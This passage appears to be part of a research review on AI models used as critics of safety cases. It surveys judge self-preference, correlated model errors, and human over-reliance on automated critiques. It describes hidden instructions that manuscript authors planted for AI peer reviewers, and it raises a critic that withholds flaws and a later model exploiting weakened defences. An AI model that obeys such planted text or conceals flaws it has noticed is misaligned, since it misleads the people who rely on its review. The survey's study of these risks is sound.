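*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates self-preference from answer quality by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. If a model ranks its own answer second and outside judges rank it fourth, the quality of the answer can't explain the gap. On one set of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. The judges favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount.

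The judges showed the bias without knowing who had written the answers, and telling them reduced it by about 8 per cent, so anonymity gives little protection. Removing the scoring rubric didn't reduce the bias, and earlier research had found that the bias persists even with fully objective rubrics.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses another design, in which models from several families score answers from all the families, but never their own. It also records how predictable each answer's wording is to the judge, because models may favour text just because it seems familiar.

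Some researchers doubt that the bias is as large as it looks. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), an analysis by Roytburg and colleagues attributed about 90 per cent of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions. The bias may also depend on the task. Zubeldia and colleagues used models from three companies to judge whether a review had mentioned a planted error. The judges were no more generous to reviews by models from their own company, with average differences of −1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and −0.2 in machine learning. However, these judges had an answer key, which a critic of a real safety case doesn't have.

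For a safety case, it may not matter much whether a model overlooks gaps in its own draft out of favouritism or ignorance. A model that wrongly treats one attempt per task as enough to draw out an AI model's abilities could leave that premise out of a draft and then fail to notice the omission in a review. Using a model from another company as the reviewer should help, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

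### How much a second opinion adds

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Even unrelated models would sometimes agree more than chance predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

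Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a different measure of similarity. If the trend has continued, today's best models may be less useful as checks on each other than one would expect of models from different companies.

Shared errors also distort grading. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's. The grading model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company.

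More recent work estimates what a panel of judges is worth. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel has roughly the value of this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The following results come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026). The tasks were to classify how statements relate, choose the better of two answers, and label products for sale.

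| Source | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.36 even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. If critics of safety cases are as correlated as these judges, no panel of them could match the eight independent critics needed in the invented example of clean reports. The formula is only a rough guide here because it describes the reliability of an average vote, not the chance that every critic misses the same flaw. But the panel of nine did make shared errors, with all nine judges wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced less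 than one such item.

Choosing judges from different families somewhat reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors either. *RTLReviewBench* recommends combining different models over running one model repeatedly.

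Different tools and sources may add more variety than different models. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which planted errors several reviewing systems caught. Claude Code's catches had a correlation of 0.48 with those of a group of single models that used the same long prompt, but only 0.27 with those of SKEPTHICAL, the system that always downloads the cited papers. For a safety case, one critic might read the argument while another checks the test logs and a third starts from a list of past accidents.

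When a panel of critics searches for flaws, it seems better to collect every serious doubt and check each one than to take a majority vote, which would throw out any flaw that only one critic noticed. However, checking every doubt creates more work for people.

Agreement among models is a poor substitute for testing a claim. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a vulnerability in the widely used OpenSSL software. A single practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist. In the invented hacking case too, rerunning a few tasks would tell us more than asking another fifty models.

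### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The author of a document can also try to influence the critic directly. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such papers on arXiv. Some of the instructions were simple requests for a positive review, while others were detailed frameworks for the evaluation. The paper rejects the defence that the instructions were a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors.

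*MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for AI reviewers, noted a month later that researchers had not adequately measured how well such instructions work, and included a test for it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, judges gave more weight to their own instructions and the task description than to a line they found while inspecting the work. This is indirect evidence that text inside a document influences a reviewer less than the prompt does, but it does not show that such text has no influence.

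Elsevier bans the use of AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it. A ban is of little use to a regulator or developer that wants AI critics to read safety cases. They could instead require authors to submit plain text and have a person or a separate program look for passages addressed to the critic. These checks would not help against a critic with aims of its own, which might withhold flaws it had noticed.

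## Experiments with people who rely on automated critiques

A model critic can find real flaws in a safety case and still make the review worse, because a person has to decide what to do about its report. That person may accept a mistaken criticism, dismiss a correct one, or stop looking for flaws that the report leaves out.

### Two ways to trust a critic too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on clinical reasoning.

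With a safety case, this bias can lead reviewers to accept a false criticism. A critic might report that nobody rechecked the automatic grader's marks when an appendix describes the recheck, and the team might then spend a week repeating it. The bias can also lead reviewers to relax after a clean report and skim a chapter they would otherwise have checked. Relaxing is usually more dangerous, because people who try to fix a nonexistent flaw may well notice the mistake, but nothing prompts them to look again for a flaw the critic missed. A clean report from a mediocre critic also lowers the chance of a fatal flaw only slightly, so reviewers who relax could easily end up worse off than with no critic.

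In most experiments, researchers give participants wrong advice and count how often the participants follow it. No published experiment appears to have given reviewers a flawed safety case along with a report that lists no flaws.

### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The model is long out of date, but the study compared people alone, the model alone and both together. It used one set of subtle bugs that paid contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's code and another of ChatGPT's own mistakes that a contractor had already noticed.

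The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, the programming language, and took about 50 minutes per review. Those who worked with CriticGPT started from its comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than people did alone. The results for ChatGPT's own mistakes show what each side contributed:

| Reviewer | How complete the critiques were | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
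|---|---|---|
| People alone | Least complete | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More complete | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About as complete as CriticGPT alone | In between |

People working with CriticGPT helped mainly by removing its false claims. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so the teams were no more thorough than the model alone.

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, and the more likely it was to invent one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

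score = predicted human rating + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which report more bugs, both real and imaginary. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance was best. For a safety case, the best balance would depend on how many doubts the team has time to check.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings only 6 per cent of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, and some readers may have believed false critiques.

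### Starting from a model's list

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's review changes where people look. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review the programs. The developers did 24 reviews from scratch, 24 starting from a list by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a perfect list of the planted problems, which they believed a model had produced.

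| | No list | GPT-4's list | Perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems on the list | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Average number that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average number in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |

GPT-4's lists contained an average of 42 per cent of the planted problems. Developers who received these lists found almost none of the rest. If they had searched as successfully as those without a list, they would have found about half of the remaining 58 per cent, for a total of roughly 71 per cent. GPT-4 may have listed the easy problems and missed the hard ones, which would explain part of the shortfall. But the developers also concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had mentioned. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 in reviews without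 a list.

This result is the closest these experiments come to showing people checking less carefully after a clean report, because the developers seem to have assumed that lines not on the list were sound. They did keep looking to some extent, adding nearly five problems of their own per review, but these were rarely the planted ones. Two other developers judged GPT-4's additional problems less severe than the planted ones. Neither kind of list saved time or made the developers more confident.

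### Help that lowered accuracy

How a model presents its findings can determine whether they help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using a model that checks facts. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Working alone, the fact-checking model judged 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences correctly and the average worker 75.1 per cent.

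The main experiment covered the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident, where it was right only about 60 per cent of the time. Each group of workers saw a different part of its output. Only search results and source quotations, shown without the model's reasoning or verdict, significantly raised overall accuracy. When the model's hidden verdict was right, workers with this evidence scored 79.3 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent for those without help. When it was wrong, the two groups scored 64.0 and 61.5 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

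Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right, at 86 per cent. But they did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. The instructions had warned them in several places that the model could be mistaken. Showing workers two opposing arguments avoided this harm but didn't improve their results, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

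As the workers gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose to 82.7 per cent, and the evidence no longer helped them with the uncertain sentences. The full output, with its verdict and confidence score, lowered their accuracy on those sentences below the unaided level. Reviewers of safety cases are also skilled, so a critic's verdict could make them less accurate while its evidence would not. However, the harm arose on sentences chosen because the model was unsure. Using the model's verdict for the other sentences and, for the uncertain ones, the majority vote of workers shown the evidence gave 91.3 per cent accuracy, higher than the model alone.

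Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar approach with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people, none of them recruited as experts. On the questions where the model was least confident, people who saw its two most likely answers scored 38.3 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent for people without help and 37.7 per cent for the model alone. Help from the model raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but people who saw the model's wrong answers were no less accurate than people without help.

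People tended to focus on the first suggested answer even when the second was correct. Reviewers given a ranked list of doubts about a safety case could likewise focus on the first doubt, which would matter because models are poor at ranking flaws.

Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones and give people the parts it was unsure about. This made no difference on three tests of detecting deception. The model divided a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. On a small set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 42 points. A critic that divides a safety case into claims for people to check could similarly omit the question of whether the claims together support the conclusion.

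### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine has the best evidence on how professionals respond to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

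The group whose advice contained errors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and the group with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

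In a simulated study with 223 health professionals, wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. This is a bad sign for safety cases, where checking one doubt may mean searching hundreds of documents.

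*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much experience helps when an automated suggestion is wrong. The researchers told 27 radiologists that an AI product had suggested a category for each of 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. A team that has used the same critic on several safety cases may likewise trust it because its earlier critiques were right. However, the suggestions in the study came from the researchers rather than a working product, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong.

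Doctors can also trust a model too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved diagnosis in a trial with 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, an insignificant difference, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts tend most strongly to override algorithms. Simply telling safety engineers to be more sceptical of a critic could therefore make them dismiss more of its correct doubts.

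### Judging first

An obvious safeguard is for reviewers to write down their own doubts before they see the critic's. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order for code review but didn't test it. At ICLR 2025, reviewers received a model's feedback only after writing a review, but the experiment didn't compare this with the opposite order.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgment, and that explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect on physicians. This supports having people judge first, although deferring less improves accuracy only if the advice they reject is mostly wrong.

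The order of assessment also affects the model. Everett, Koshy and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians and an AI system each assessed patients' cases, with the AI going either first or second and then summarising where they agreed and disagreed. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News) reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses fully overlapped with the clinician's three initial ones 48 per cent of the time when it went second, but only 3 per cent when it went first. This happened even though the researchers had instructed it to reason independently. A reviewer who judges a safety case first should therefore not show the model their notes, because its agreement would then be only weak evidence that they are right.

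Another safeguard is to make people look for assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan from options written by GPT-4o. A second group considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

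The group that identified assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, but only its difference from the "what if" group was significant. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group that identified assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with the group without an exercise. That analysis also contradicts the raw results on which tasks were harder, so Ghosh and colleagues may have reversed the coding of accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether looking for assumptions is better than an ordinary review. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so their preferences did not reliably show which exercise worked better.

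None of these experiments involved safety cases. The ICLR experiment involved peer review, but it didn't test whether reviewers catch a model's errors or pass them on. Baumann and colleagues call for user studies of that question.

### Approving a document that nobody understands

A model can also help write the safety case that people then have to judge. In a 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. A model can now produce a coherent document without anyone gaining that understanding. Pressure on developers to release systems quickly also leaves less time for scrutiny. An executive could then approve an argument that neither they nor their staff could defend.

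A safety case can be coherent because its authors have left out awkward facts, smoothed over experts' disagreements or drawn the system's boundary too narrowly. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call this danger "pathological coherence". A critic that looks for contradictions would find few in such a case.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured whether decision-makers understand AI-written safety cases less well than human-written ones. People could also produce empty paperwork long before language models existed, a problem the Nimrod review warned about.

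Their proposed remedy is a personal understanding statement, in which the decision-maker argues that their own understanding is sufficient for the decision. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each of these, the decision-maker has to demonstrate five abilities. For the safety argument in the invented hacking case, they might look like this:

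| Ability | What the decision-maker might have to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how a low test score supports the conclusion |
| Explain | Put the argument in their own words for a sceptic |
| Predict | Say what would follow if extra attempts doubled the score |
| Challenge | Suggest why the tests might understate the model's ability |
| Revise | Say how the argument would have to change if the tasks proved unrealistic |

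Decision-makers list what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they have to fill the gap, rely on the understanding of someone they can justify trusting, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest tests such as defending the safety case without AI assistance and responding to an automated output that is plausible but logically flawed. The second test resembles the medical trials with planted errors. The group hasn't yet run these tests, so it is unknown whether people who pass them make better decisions.

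### Writing to satisfy the critic

Authors who know which model will review their safety case can run it themselves and revise until it produces no more objections. Some revisions will fix real flaws, but others will only change the wording that triggered an objection.

The CriticGPT study offers indirect evidence that this could work. McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors who inserted bugs to check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the models and the research team to find. The contractors were trying to fool the critic, which most people who write safety cases presumably wouldn't do.

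Even honest authors could make a clean report nearly worthless by rerunning the critic. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 safety cases are fatally flawed, and the critic raises an alarm on 40 per cent of the flawed cases and 20 per cent of the sound ones. If authors dismissed each alarm as false, ran the critic up to five times and submitted the first clean report, about 297 of the flawed cases and nearly all of the sound ones would get a clean report, assuming the runs err independently. The chance of a fatal flaw after a clean report would then be 29.8 per cent, compared with 24 per cent after a single run and 30 per cent with no report. Regulators could prevent this by running the critic themselves or requiring authors to submit every report.

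A developer might also cite a passed review as evidence of safety without saying what it covered or how many attempts it took. Anthropic published the scope of its models' reviews, but a reader who knows only that Claude reviewed a system card could think it endorsed the card's conclusions, when it only checked the card's candour. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a slower danger, in which a company relies too much on AI and lets its defences weaken, leaving openings for a later model to exploit. None of the studies here observed these problems in a safety case.

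### What people miss on their own

Unaided reviewers also miss many problems. Developers without a list found only half of the problems Tufano and colleagues planted, and CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors did. A critic that helps a team find 60 per cent of the flaws instead of 50 is useful even if the team sometimes follows its bad advice.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) supports this reply with a legal task. Reviewers checked whether cases met a series of requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The AI assistant did better than unaided people on every requirement. People who used the assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them. They generally did better than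 either unaided people or the assistant alone.

However, reviewers of default judgments have a list of requirements to check, and an unstated assumption in a safety case is on no such list. To test whether automated critiques also help people find unstated assumptions, researchers could give engineers safety cases with a planted flaw and randomly assign them no report, a report that names the flaw, or a report that finds no problems. Half of the engineers with a report would see it before writing down their own doubts, and half would see it afterwards. Comparing engineers whose report found no problems with those who received no report would show how much less carefully people check a case after being told it is sound.
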